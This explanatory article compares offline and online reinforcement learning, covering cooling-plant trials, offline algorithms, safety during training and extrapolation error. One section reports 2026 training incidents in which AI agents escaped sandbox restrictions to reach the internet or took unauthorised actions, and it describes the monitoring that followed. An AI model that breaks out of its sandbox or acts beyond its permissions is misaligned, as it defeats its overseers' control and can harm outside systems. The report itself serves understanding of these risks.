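# Learning Policies Without Live Interaction: Effects on Safety Risk, Real-World Trials and Simulator Building

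## How a policy is trained with and without acting in the world

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. A household thermostat, for example, switches the heating on if the room is colder than 20 degrees. To run a cooling plant or steer a robot arm, engineers now often use a neural network as the policy, which takes in sensor readings and outputs commands. Medical researchers study policies that recommend treatments. Control engineers call a policy a feedback controller, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably. A neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules, and training requires examples of actions and of what followed them.

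A policy can learn from examples it generates by acting on the real system during training, which is called live interaction. It can also learn from records of what people or other controllers did, such as plant logs or treatment histories. The choice affects who bears the risk of early mistakes, how long the work ties up real equipment, and whether anyone has to build a simulator first.

### A cooling plant as the example

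Many large buildings are cooled with chilled water. A chiller plant cools the water, pumps send it round the building, and cooling towers outside release the heat it brings back. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane used a learned policy to control two such plants. One served a university campus, the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned policy and Trane's hand-written rules ran on alternating days so that the two could be compared.

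The *state* describes the plant at one moment. Here it was a list of 50 sensor measurements, including temperatures, water flow rates and which machines were on, updated every five minutes. The *action* is what the controller sends back, in this case 12 values that included setpoints (targets, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller) and on/off commands. The *reward* is a single number that scores each step. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy the plant consumed during each five-minute step, so lower consumption earned a higher reward.

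A controller that chased only the next reward could do badly, because a setting can cost energy now and save more later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that setting A uses 40 kilowatt-hours in this interval and 40 in the next, while setting B uses 44 and then 30. A wins on the first reward, −40 against −44. B wins on the total, −74 against −80. That total is the *return*, and raising it is the purpose of training. In general the return is

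r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1 and cut the sum off after a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand than discounting.

A *value function* estimates the return in advance. The most useful version, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If Q is accurate, choosing the action with the highest Q in each state gives a better policy with little extra work.

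Besides saving energy, the controller at the two sites had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, to keep occupants comfortable and equipment safe. Luo and colleagues kept these limits out of the reward and considered an action's energy use only if the action met them.

### The online loop

In *online reinforcement learning*, the current policy gathers the data used to improve it. At each step, the cooling plant's software read the sensors and generated about 100,000 candidate actions within the permitted limits. For each candidate, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained readings. The software discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and sent one of the others to the plant. It then added the result, including the metered energy use, to the data set. Each day the system retrained the networks on the data collected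 so far and switched to the new version.

On ordinary steps, the software selected which candidate action to send to the plant by favouring low predicted energy use and penalising actions on which the networks' predictions differed. On a random share of steps, it instead favoured those actions because trying them would yield the most informative data. This is called *exploration*, and it matters because a controller that never varies its settings produces no evidence about the settings it leaves out.

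Training produces successive versions of the policy, π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, up to the final one, π_K. Each version before π_K runs the plant to generate the data that turn it into the next version. These earlier versions are *partially trained policies*, meaning policies that run the plant before training has ended. A better update rule may need fewer of them, but it cannot avoid running the plant with them, because the loop has no other source of data.

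The trials at the two sites lasted three months each. The controllers alternated by day, so the learned one ran for about 45 days at each site. Because it was retrained daily, it was hardly ever the same on any two of those days.

A partially trained policy can still perform well. The learned controller kept to the limits on sensor readings about as well as the hand-written rules did, and it used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It had help from the building's own management system, which checked each command for safety and could change it before it reached the equipment. The savings grew as the trial went on, which is consistent with more data improving the policy, although Luo and colleagues also mention software fixes and autumn weather as possible causes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the trials as two live field experiments rather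 than a broad, lasting rollout, which seems right.

### Training away from the plant

The simplest way to use records is to copy the behavior in them. In *imitation learning*, a developer takes pairs of states and actions from an expert, who may be a person or an existing controller, and trains a network to predict the action from the state. The method needs no reward. If trained on the cooling plant's old logs, the network would behave roughly like Trane's rules, and the electricity bill would be about the same. Imitation is useful when the expert is good and nobody can write down how the expert does it, but much less so when the aim is to beat the expert.

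*Offline reinforcement learning* also starts from a fixed set of records but uses the rewards in them, so it can try to outperform the *behaviour policy*, the person or controller that produced the records. One example is fitted Q iteration, which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) studied in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. It learns from records that each hold a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

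1. In the first round, fit a function that predicts the reward from the state and the action. This is a value function that looks one step ahead.
2. In the second round, give each record a new target: its reward, plus γ times the highest value that the first-round function assigns to any action in the next state. Fit the function again to these targets.
3. Repeat. After N rounds the function looks N steps ahead.
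4. At the end, let the policy choose the action with the highest value in each state.

If a record shows a reward of −40, the best first-round value in the next state is −30 and γ is 0.9, then the second-round target is −40 + 0.9 × (−30), or −67. All the rounds use the same records, and none involves acting on the plant. Training this way can improve on copying the operators because it uses the highest value in the next state. If one operator found a good way from state A to state B and another found a good way onward from B, taking the highest value at B combines the two, even if no operator ever did both.

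The same step can also cause problems, because "any action" includes actions that the records barely contain. Logs from routine rule-based control cover few of the possible states and actions, as *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) notes for data centres. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between the records and the states the new policy encounters or the actions it takes *distribution shift*.

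Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took this route in a commercial data centre. They considered it nearly impossible to let a policy learn on a working data centre, and a faithful simulator too costly to build. Their state had around 80 dimensions, with new readings every two to five minutes. Each action set a fan speed and a valve opening for every air-cooling unit, or 22 values for a room with 11 units. The reward fell with the cube of the fan speed, because fan power rises that way, and it fell further as the air in front of the servers approached and passed a temperature threshold. Luo and colleagues had kept temperature limits outside the reward, whereas Zhan and colleagues included them as penalties. In 2,000 hours of experiments in the production centre, their system cut cooling energy use by 14 to 21%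 without breaking a safety or operational limit.

A *simulator* keeps the trial and error but moves it into software. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a model of the building that uses differential equations to compute temperatures and energy use from the weather, the load of the servers and the control settings. Training starts from a situation that the sensors really recorded. The program tries out various airflow settings, the simulator computes the next state and the reward for each, and the pairs of state and action with the best rewards become the training data for the policy. Bad settings do their damage only on paper. At one pilot region the resulting policy reduced the energy use of the supply fans by 20% and water use by 4%, on average. (These figures do not rank the methods. Luo and colleagues measured a whole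 chiller plant, Zhan and colleagues the cooling of server rooms, and Meta a set of fans, each against a different baseline.)

Meta calls its method "offline", though not in the usual sense of offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on a fixed set of records. Meta's training happens away from the live plant, but the simulator supplies new data for as long as it runs.

### Batch, off-policy and offline

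Offline learning can also be confused with *off-policy* learning. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions chosen by a policy other than the current one, so it can reuse old data. Most such algorithms store all their data in a buffer and sample from it repeatedly, but the buffer usually keeps growing as each new version of the policy collects more. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) show in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the formal difference is small. Their general recipe for Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, includes a number S, which sets how many new steps to collect before the next update. If the buffer is filled with old records and S is set to zero, the method is offline. They add that many algorithms that work well off-policy then stop working well, so the new data was evidently doing more than enlarging the buffer.

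Learning from a fixed set of records is older than the word "offline". Ernst and colleagues called it batch mode. By their definition, a batch algorithm produces its policy in a single step from a set of records, while an online algorithm produces a sequence of policies as the data come in. This difference matters for partially trained policies. The name was ambiguous, because "batch" can also describe a method that collects some data, updates the policy and then collects more. In 2012 Lange and colleagues separated "pure" batch learning, with one fixed set, from "growing" batch learning, with repeated additions. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, studied the growing kind. In each round, a fixed policy collects a batch of data, and the developer may then update the policy before the next round. They note that a bad policy is unacceptable in any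 round. The daily retraining at the two cooling plants followed much the same pattern.

Levine and colleagues chose the term "offline" to avoid these ambiguities. In their account, the data are collected once and do not change during training, and the policy is deployed only after training is complete. Unlike the intermediate versions in the sequence π₀ to π_K, those in offline training are only stages of a computation and never run the plant.

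### How much live interaction remains

That definition covers only training. A developer also has to choose the algorithm's settings, decide which of several trained policies to use, and perhaps adjust the chosen policy later. Any of these steps can involve the real system, so *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) divides work called offline RL into four categories.

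| Setting | Result of training on records | Live interaction before deployment | Live adaptation after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One policy | None | None |
| Selection before deployment | A set of policies | A limited number of test runs, to pick the best | None |
| Selection after deployment | A set of policies | None | Switching between the policies according to live results |
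| Offline-to-online | One policy | Limited | Further training on live data |

In the cooling plant, *zero-shot* means that the engineers train one controller on the old logs, switch it on and don't change it afterward. They have to get everything right using only those logs, including the settings of the training algorithm.

*Selection before deployment* allows engineers to use live trials to choose among controllers that have already been trained. Suppose they train eight controllers with different settings, the number that Jackson and colleagues compared at a time in their experiments, and run each on the plant for a few days. The controllers don't learn during the trials, but the engineers' choice depends on data that only live running could supply. If one of the eight is dangerous, the trial can reveal this only once that controller is running the plant. The results are also noisy. A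 controller looks better on a mild day, which is why Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and load. Jackson and colleagues build this into their protocol by letting each test run return a single uncertain score and counting the runs against a budget. They also find that many published results belong to this setting, although the papers present the tuning as a technical detail.

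With *selection after deployment*, controllers are compared in regular service, so the building's occupants experience the weaker ones on their trial days. *Offline-to-online* training goes further, because the policy keeps learning by acting after it has learned from recorded data. Nguyen, Wang and Lorido-Botran propose such a system for managing data centres, SibylOpt, which learns first from historical traces and then continues learning in operation, adding to its data as the workload changes. Partially trained versions therefore manage the data centre during the second stage, though the first of them has already learned from the traces.

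Only the zero-shot setting, then, is strictly "without live interaction", and even there the phrase applies only to training. Someone's earlier actions produced the logs, and the finished controller acts on the plant. Real projects can be hard to classify. For example, Zhan and colleagues compared their method with its rivals on a purpose-built test facility with 22 servers and one cooling unit, which is real hardware but not the data centre the policy was for.

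### The three claims

Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, claims three advantages for training a policy from existing records. The first is safety, because gathering data by acting is often dangerous, and training from records never puts a half-trained policy in charge of a real plant, robot or patient. The second is lower cost, because gathering data by acting is generally very expensive, and existing records replace the many real-world trials that online learning would need. The third is that nobody has to build an accurate simulator, which is hard to do, because the policy can learn from what the real system did.

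## The argument from the danger of partially trained policies

Kumar's safety claim rests on an argument with four premises.

1. Early in training, a policy acts badly.
2. To improve, an online learner has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.
3. On some systems, a single bad action does lasting harm.
4. Training on records sends no actions to the system.

Therefore training on records does the system no harm, while online training on one of these systems probably does.

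The first half of the conclusion follows from premise 4 alone, but it matters because of the other premises. If early policies acted well or their mistakes did no damage, there would be no safety reason to keep them away from the plant.

Harm here means damage to the system or to the people who depend on it. Researchers rarely measure harm directly and instead count *violations*, the steps or episodes in which some quantity crosses a limit set by the designer. (An *episode* is one complete run of the task, such as one drive or one day of cooling.) A violation may do no damage, as when a server room is half a degree above its temperature limit for five minutes.

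### The premises on four systems

The argument is weakest for video games. A network that starts with random weights presses buttons at random and loses, and it must explore to learn what the buttons do. But the developer can restart the game, having lost only time, so training on recorded games instead would not make anyone safer.

Driving a car satisfies every premise of the argument, since a car steered at random leaves the road within seconds, and a learner with no other information can find out that swerving is dangerous only by swerving. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated tasks for measuring safety during training, used the example of a self-driving car that should be able to learn to avoid accidents without having any.

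Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume *ergodicity*, meaning that from any state a suitable policy can eventually reach any other state. Restarting makes a game ergodic, but a car has no equivalent way to undo a crash. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many practical systems break this assumption because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action.

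A patient cannot restart either, but early treatment policies are not necessarily bad. A developer would start from usual care rather than random doses and allow small departures from it, so the early versions might be about as good as the doctors. Medicine also has an accepted form of exploration, the randomised trial, with consent and rules for stopping early. Live learning is hazardous for patients partly because a drug's damage may show only after many more people have taken it, and a learner that updates on short-term results would keep prescribing it in the meantime.

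In the mixed case, the cooling plant, Luo and colleagues' controller was retrained daily and stayed within its limits about as well as the hand-written rules did, with the building's own safety checks as backup. Early policies act badly when they start from scratch and have no outside safeguards, and neither was true of this controller.

One bad action also might not do lasting harm to such a plant. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed a controller for a data centre that cools its servers with outside air in a hot, humid climate. They trained the policy against neural networks fitted to measurements from a test facility, so that trial and error could not overheat real servers. They observed that the need for trial and error had kept reinforcement learning out of most data centres with tight temperature requirements.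 But their own measurements suggest that brief overheating is fairly harmless. Over 18 months, servers from four manufacturers lost no computing performance in supply air of up to 37°C.

Humidity worried them more. Outside air carries contaminants that absorb moisture above a certain humidity and form corrosive pastes and acids. Corrosion takes time, so the policy to fear in this plant is one that holds a bad setting for weeks, and an operator who watches the sensors has a chance to notice that. (Computing performance is not lifespan, so the heat may have done some slow damage too.)

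Premise 4 holds for all four systems because offline training requires it by definition. In practice, it fails as soon as an engineer runs a partially trained policy on the plant to check progress.

### Where harm can arise

A project that ends with a working policy can do harm in four places, so its total harm is

H = H_data + H_train + H_select + H_use

An online learner gathers its data by training, so the table counts those actions once, under training.

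| Part | Online learner | Policy trained on records |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Counted under training | None added by routine records; some if people act specially to produce data |
| Training | Mistakes of every partially trained version | Zero |
| Selecting a policy | Live trials, often with a separate live training run for each candidate | Zero if developers choose from records alone; otherwise the candidates' mistakes |
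| Using it | Mistakes of the final policy | Mistakes of the final policy |

The argument sets H_train to zero. It has no bearing on the other three terms.

H_data is often zero as well, but for a different reason. Harm counts against a project only if the project caused it. Suppose the logs show that the cooling plant's old rules once let a shop overheat. The shopkeeper was uncomfortable, but the plant had to run anyway, so this would have happened whether or not anyone later trained a policy on the logs. The same holds for harm recorded in treatment histories from ordinary care.

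This stops being true when developers want better data than routine operation provides. If they ask the operators to try unusual setpoints for a month, the project is responsible for any trouble that month. Developers have a reason to ask, since routine logs cover few of the possible states and actions. The records that cause the least harm to collect therefore tend to be the least informative, and the harm avoided may be offset by a higher H_use if a policy trained on them fails at first use in situations the logs never covered.

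The risk of using live test runs to choose among finished controllers is easy to overlook because no partially trained policy is involved. But a finished controller with badly chosen settings can send the same dangerous command as a half-trained one.

Training from records can have a further advantage here that Kumar's argument leaves out. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, note that researchers retrain agents from scratch many times to tune settings and check that results repeat. Each rerun takes only computing time offline, but trying eight settings on a live plant would mean going through the mistakes of early training eight times.

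### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an online learner starts out breaking a safety limit in 20% of episodes. The rate falls evenly to 1% over 1,000 training episodes and stays there, so it averages 10.5% during training, or about 105 violations. Suppose a second policy is trained on records, and that gathering the records and selecting the policy do no harm. This policy has no violations in training, but it breaks the limit in 3% of episodes once in use because its data were incomplete.

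After N episodes of use, the online learner has 105 + 0.01N violations in total and the offline policy has 0.03N. These are equal when

N = 105 / (0.03 − 0.01) = 5,250

Both totals are then 157.5. The offline policy has done less harm before that point and more after it. In general, the break-even point is the number of violations in online training divided by the difference between the two policies' violation rates in use, so it is very sensitive to how good the offline policy is.

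| Offline policy's violation rate in use | Episodes of use until the totals are equal |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | Never |
| 1.5% | 21,000 |
| 2% | 10,500 |
| 3% | 5,250 |
| 6% | 2,100 |

Whether 5,250 episodes is a long time depends on the system. If an episode is one day at one cooling plant, the offline policy's total mistakes stay lower for more than 14 years, and the owner will probably have replaced the chillers by then. If an episode is a car journey and the developer copies the policy to 1,000 cars, the totals become equal during each car's sixth trip. The number of copies matters because the online learner makes its training mistakes only once, while every copy of the offline policy makes mistakes at the higher rate.

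The comparison also depends on when counting begins. The calculation above assumes that both policies enter use at the same moment and ignores whatever controlled the offline policy's plant while the online learner was training. If the offline policy was already running during those 1,000 episodes, it had 30 violations in them, and the totals are instead equal 4,750 episodes after the start.

Adding up violations treats them all as equally bad. Those early in training might be worse, because an untrained policy can exceed a limit by a wide margin. If each violation in training did twice the damage of one in use, the break-even point would double to 10,500 episodes. If supervisors caught the training violations early and halved the damage, it would fall to 2,625.

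Adding up violations does not work when a single violation is irreversible. At a rate of 20%, the first violation comes after 5 episodes on average, and at 3% it comes after 33. Nobody would accept either rate when a patient's life is at stake. The premise about lasting harm is a reason against online training, but it is nearly as strong a reason against deploying this offline policy. For systems where one mistake is final, keeping partially trained policies away is necessary but far from sufficient, and most of the work is in showing that the finished policy is good enough.

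### Violations measured during online training

How bad are early policies in practice? Researchers measure this almost entirely in simulation, where violations hurt no one.

In 2019, developers trained most agents in simulators. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected a shift to training in the real world, because some things, such as how people interact with AI systems, are hard to simulate. They therefore built Safety Gym to compare algorithms by how well agents avoided harmful mistakes while learning, as well as by their final performance.

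The field was slow to follow this up. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), the metrics in common benchmarks either ignored safety during training or gave only a general impression of it. The paper proposed a measure based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, since ten unsafe steps in a row are usually worse than ten separate ones. On a task where a simulated robot circles inside a boundary, one algorithm's score fell from 0.71 to 0.26 between an earlier and a later stage of training. Another's fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, so more training alone does not necessarily correct unsafe early behaviour.

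Still, the mistakes tend to come early. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded the point in training by which 90% of all violations had occurred, and found that violations became much rarer in the later stages. The invented example assumes roughly this pattern, though a real curve need not be straight.

*CRAX* has the most detailed recent figures. Tomilin and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks for 500 million steps each, with ten repeats. Every task has a cost as well as a reward: the robot incurs cost by touching an obstacle, say, or by exceeding a speed limit. A policy counts as safe if its cost per episode stays below a budget d of 25. To measure safety along the way, they averaged the excess over the budget across the whole of training:

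overshoot = average of max(C(t) − d, 0) / d

where C(t) is the policy's cost per episode after t steps of training. If a robot's cost was 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second, the excess was 25 for half the time and zero for the rest, which gives an overshoot of 0.5. The quiet second half earns no credit against the first.

Tomilin and colleagues compared four algorithms designed to respect such budgets, on the easiest version of each task. On two of the eight tasks, none exceeded the budget, but even an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost finished within it, so the limit was hardly a constraint. On a task that made a humanoid robot keep to a speed limit, all four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by an average of more than the entire budget. The fourth stayed within the budget but barely learned the task. On two navigation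 tasks, every algorithm exceeded the budget noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues give an explanation close to premise 2, that an agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

P3O learned fastest on average, but it also had the highest overshoot on all but one of the tasks where any algorithm exceeded the budget. This weakens the case for trying to shorten the dangerous phase simply by learning faster.

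Ignorance is not the only cause of violations. *CAPSULE* (2026) tested a method that learns a model of the robot from existing data before it starts to practise, and then uses the model to correct actions that look unsafe. On a one-legged hopping robot it had the fewest violations of all the methods compared. The method with the most violations also collected more reward, and did so because it disregarded the limits. When breaking a limit pays, more training can make a policy better at breaking it, whether the data come from live practice or from records. (The *CAPSULE* figures come from ten test episodes after each update, so they show how safe each version was and leave out what happened while the agents gathered data.)

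These results support the premise that early policies act badly. A large reservation is that the robots in *CRAX* started with no knowledge of the task and had nobody to stop them, and hardly anyone would run a real plant that way.

### Learning live with something to fall back on

The strongest reply to the safety argument is that exploration is dangerous but can be done with safeguards. A learner that already has a cautious policy can hand control back to it before things go wrong. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method built on this idea.

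1. The developer starts with a cautious policy that keeps to the safety budget but performs poorly. It may come from records or from a rough simulator.
2. Several neural networks learn to predict what follows each action. Where their predictions differ, the method adds a penalty to the expected cost.
3. Before each live action, the software adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the system takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is under budget, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious policy acts.
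4. After each episode the networks learn from the new data, and the learner practises inside their predictions, with a bonus for reaching states about which they are uncertain. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would have stepped in.

Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that the budget is 25 and the episode has cost 10 so far. A familiar action with a pessimistic future cost of 12 brings the total to 22, so the software allows it. A less familiar action might have the same expected cost but an extra penalty of 6, which brings the total to 28, so the cautious policy takes over. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the software begins to allow actions it used to block.

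Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps every episode of training within the budget. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe on the real system and that the system's true behaviour lies within the models' margins of error. It also assumes that the system responds smoothly to changes in state and action, with known bounds, and that random disturbances are normally distributed. The guarantee depends most on the assumption about the cautious policy, which is itself a prediction of how a policy will behave, made before anyone has run it.

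They then tried the method on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while taking 60 commands a second. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. In five repeats, the car learned to earn roughly twice the cautious policy's reward and kept to the safety constraint throughout training. In simulation, the method also stayed within the limit on all five tasks where the cautious policy had learned from somewhat inaccurate physics. This is good evidence that live learning need not begin with a period of frequent crashes.

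However, SOOPER is "safe" in these results only in the sense that it limits the *expected cumulative cost*, the average total over an episode. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.05, a policy that crashes in one drive out of 20 meets the limit. That may be acceptable when a toy car hits some tyres. Wachi and colleagues contrast this kind of limit with a much stricter one that researchers use for applications such as medical treatment and planetary exploration, which requires the cost to stay below a threshold at every step with probability 1. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work. They also leave open how to learn without resets, as a policy treating a patient would have to.

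Some work addresses the stricter kind of limit, mostly on smaller problems. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) simulated an agent that explores terrain on Mars. Its method had no violations while exploring, and an earlier method had one. Avoiding violations did not make the agent overly cautious, since the method certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the earlier one, and its final policy earned a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567. A single violation could strand a real rover permanently, but a difference of one violation on one simulated terrain is weak evidence about safety.

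In the break-even example, a method that cut the violations in online training from 105 to 10 would make the totals equal after 500 episodes of use instead of 5,250. The argument for staying offline would then depend on systems where even ten violations are too many. The rival approach still uses some offline learning, because its cautious policy or first model often comes from records. The two sides disagree about whether learning should stop once the records are used up.

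### Supervision and the training incidents of 2026

People can also provide protection by watching a learner and stopping it, as in supervised live fine-tuning of robots. Supervision was recently put to a hard test in the training of language models. AI companies train these models with online reinforcement learning, in which the models act as agents on isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The isolation is supposed to make early mistakes harmless, much as a simulator does.

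In May and June 2026, agents in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs reached the internet despite restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its own agents took unauthorised actions.

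The better-known event of that summer, the July intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, happened while OpenAI was evaluating models, so it belongs with selection and testing in the four-part account. A model trained entirely on records would have sent no commands during training and so could not have reached the internet then, but it would still have had to go through evaluation.

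The monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards gives an idea of how much supervision live learning needs. Automated detectors watch the agents and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. A response time of up to an hour would be quick enough to deal with damp air in a server room, but not to supervise a car, where the supervisor must be able to brake immediately.

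## Why a policy trained on records can fail at first use

When online training ends, engineers already know roughly how the final policy behaves, because they have watched slightly earlier versions run the plant. A policy trained on records may be fully trained, meaning that more computation on the same records would not improve it, before anyone has tested it on the system. Engineers can estimate its performance from the records, but gaps in the records weaken those estimates too. Any harm the policy does in its first weeks of service counts toward H_use.

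### Distribution shift and coverage

Let μ(s, a) be the share of the records in which the system was in state s and the behaviour policy took action a. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the new policy, once running, spends in state s taking action a. Distribution shift is any difference between d and μ. It can occur when the new policy takes an unusual action in a familiar state, or when its actions lead to states the operators never reached.

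Some shift is necessary if the new policy is to beat the operators. What matters is whether the records contain enough examples of what the new policy will do. A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the two shares:

C = max over all s and a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

If the new policy behaves exactly like the old one, C is 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one setting on hot afternoons makes up 0.1% of a cooling plant's logs, but the new policy will use it 5% of the time. The ratio is 50. A year of five-minute readings gives about 100,000 entries, so the logs contain about 100 examples of something the new policy will do about 5,000 times in its first year. If the logs contain no examples of something the new policy will do, C is infinite.

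With 50 sensors, no exact state ever occurs twice, so in practice the records cover a state if they contain similar ones. How similar they need to be depends on how well the neural network generalises, which is hard to know in advance.

### How the maximum turns errors into overestimates

The target in fitted Q iteration, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), includes the highest estimated value of any action a′ in the next state s′. The reward and the next state come from the records, but the action with the highest value may be one that nobody ever tried in that state, in which case its value is the network's extrapolation.

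1. The network learns from the recorded actions but outputs a value for every action. For the unrecorded ones, some of these values are too high and others too low.
2. The maximum selects the highest value, which favours actions whose values are too high.
3. That value enters the target for the previous state, so a recorded action now has an inflated value too.
4. The next round fits the network to the inflated targets and takes the maximum again.
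5. The finished policy chooses the actions with the most inflated values.

An online learner makes the same errors but can correct them. When it tries an overrated action, it receives a lower reward than it estimated, and the next update lowers the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that overestimation can even help an online learner by leading the policy to try things it knows little about. An offline learner receives no new rewards to correct its errors, so they remain.

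Even small errors can grow large this way. Suppose every state offers five actions, each with a true value of 0, and the network's estimates have independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The errors might be 0.3, −1.1, 1.4, −0.2 and 0.1. They average 0.1, but the largest is 1.4. Over many draws, the largest of five errors averages about 1.16.

Multiplying by a discount factor of 0.99 adds a bias of 1.15 to the targets in the next round. If that round makes fresh errors of the same size, the bias becomes 0.99 × (1.15 + 1.16), or 2.29. In general

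new bias = 0.99 × (old bias + 1.163)

which reaches 11 after 10 rounds and 73 after 100, and approaches 0.99 × 1.163 / 0.01, or about 115. Every action is really worth 0, and the individual errors are hardly ever larger than 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit would be only about 10.5, so the trouble is worst for policies that look far ahead. With 50 actions instead of five, the average maximum rises to 2.25 and the limit to about 223.

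In real data, estimation errors are largest for the actions with the fewest records, so they can change which action looks best. A bias that inflated all actions equally would do no harm, because their ranking would stay the same. Suppose that the operators' usual setting has a true value of 10, which the network estimates almost exactly. Four settings that they never used are each worth 8, and the network's estimates for them have a standard deviation of 3. The chance that at least one of the four appears better than 10 is about 69%, so the policy will probably abandon a good, well-recorded setting for a worse one with no records.

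### The same data with and without control

Fujimoto and colleagues called this problem *extrapolation error* and demonstrated it with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They used three kinds of data to train DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, without interaction.

The first data set came from a full online training run of a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to the actions to vary the data. The second came from an expert that had already learned to hop. In the third and most informative experiment, two agents trained at the same time with the same algorithm on the same growing store of data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other agent did worse in every trial. Since nothing else differed, it did worse because the data showed the results of the controlling agent's mistakes and not its own.

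The offline agent also did much worse than the policy that gathered the data in the other two experiments. When trained on the expert's data, it soon began to favor actions the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Expert data has worse coverage in one respect, because it rarely shows what happens after a bad action.

Fujimoto and colleagues identified two causes besides missing data. When outcomes are partly random, a few records of an action can misrepresent what usually follows it. Training also gives most weight to situations that are common in the records, though the new policy may rarely encounter them.

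The problem persists even when a policy has only a few actions to choose from. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several algorithms on Atari games, where the only actions are joystick moves and button presses. Each data set came from a single behaviour policy, and the existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and online learning.

### Three pessimistic algorithms

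These failures are a reason not to use an ordinary off-policy algorithm on fixed records, but they do not rule out offline learning in general. Later methods rely on *pessimism*, which means they avoid actions that the records contain little evidence about, or give those actions low scores.

The most direct approach is to keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second network, G, to imitate the recorded actions. In each state, G proposes n plausible actions, and a third network may adjust each of them by at most Φ. The policy then picks the result with the highest value:

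π(s) = the aᵢ + ξᵢ with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξᵢ), where G proposes aᵢ and |ξᵢ| ≤ Φ

With one proposal and no adjustment, BCQ is plain imitation. With very many proposals and unlimited adjustment, it becomes ordinary Q-learning, with the same overestimates. The designer has to choose a point in between. In the hopping and similar experiments, BCQ matched or beat the data-gathering policy on every task. It did especially well when the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time, because it could distinguish good recorded actions from bad ones. However, it rules out any action unlike those in the records, however good that action might be.

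*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) instead changes the value function. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective, so that the network minimises

α × [average of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q over the recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

The last term measures the ordinary fit to the targets. The log-sum-exp expression is a smooth version of the maximum, so the bracket measures how far the highest estimated action value exceeds the values of the recorded actions. If a recorded action has a value of 10 and an unrecorded one has 12, the bracket is about 2.13. It falls to about 0.13 if training lowers the unrecorded action's value to 8. α sets the weight of the bracket relative to the fit to the targets.

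Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The basic proof assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability in the recorded states. CQL achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods on many benchmark tasks.

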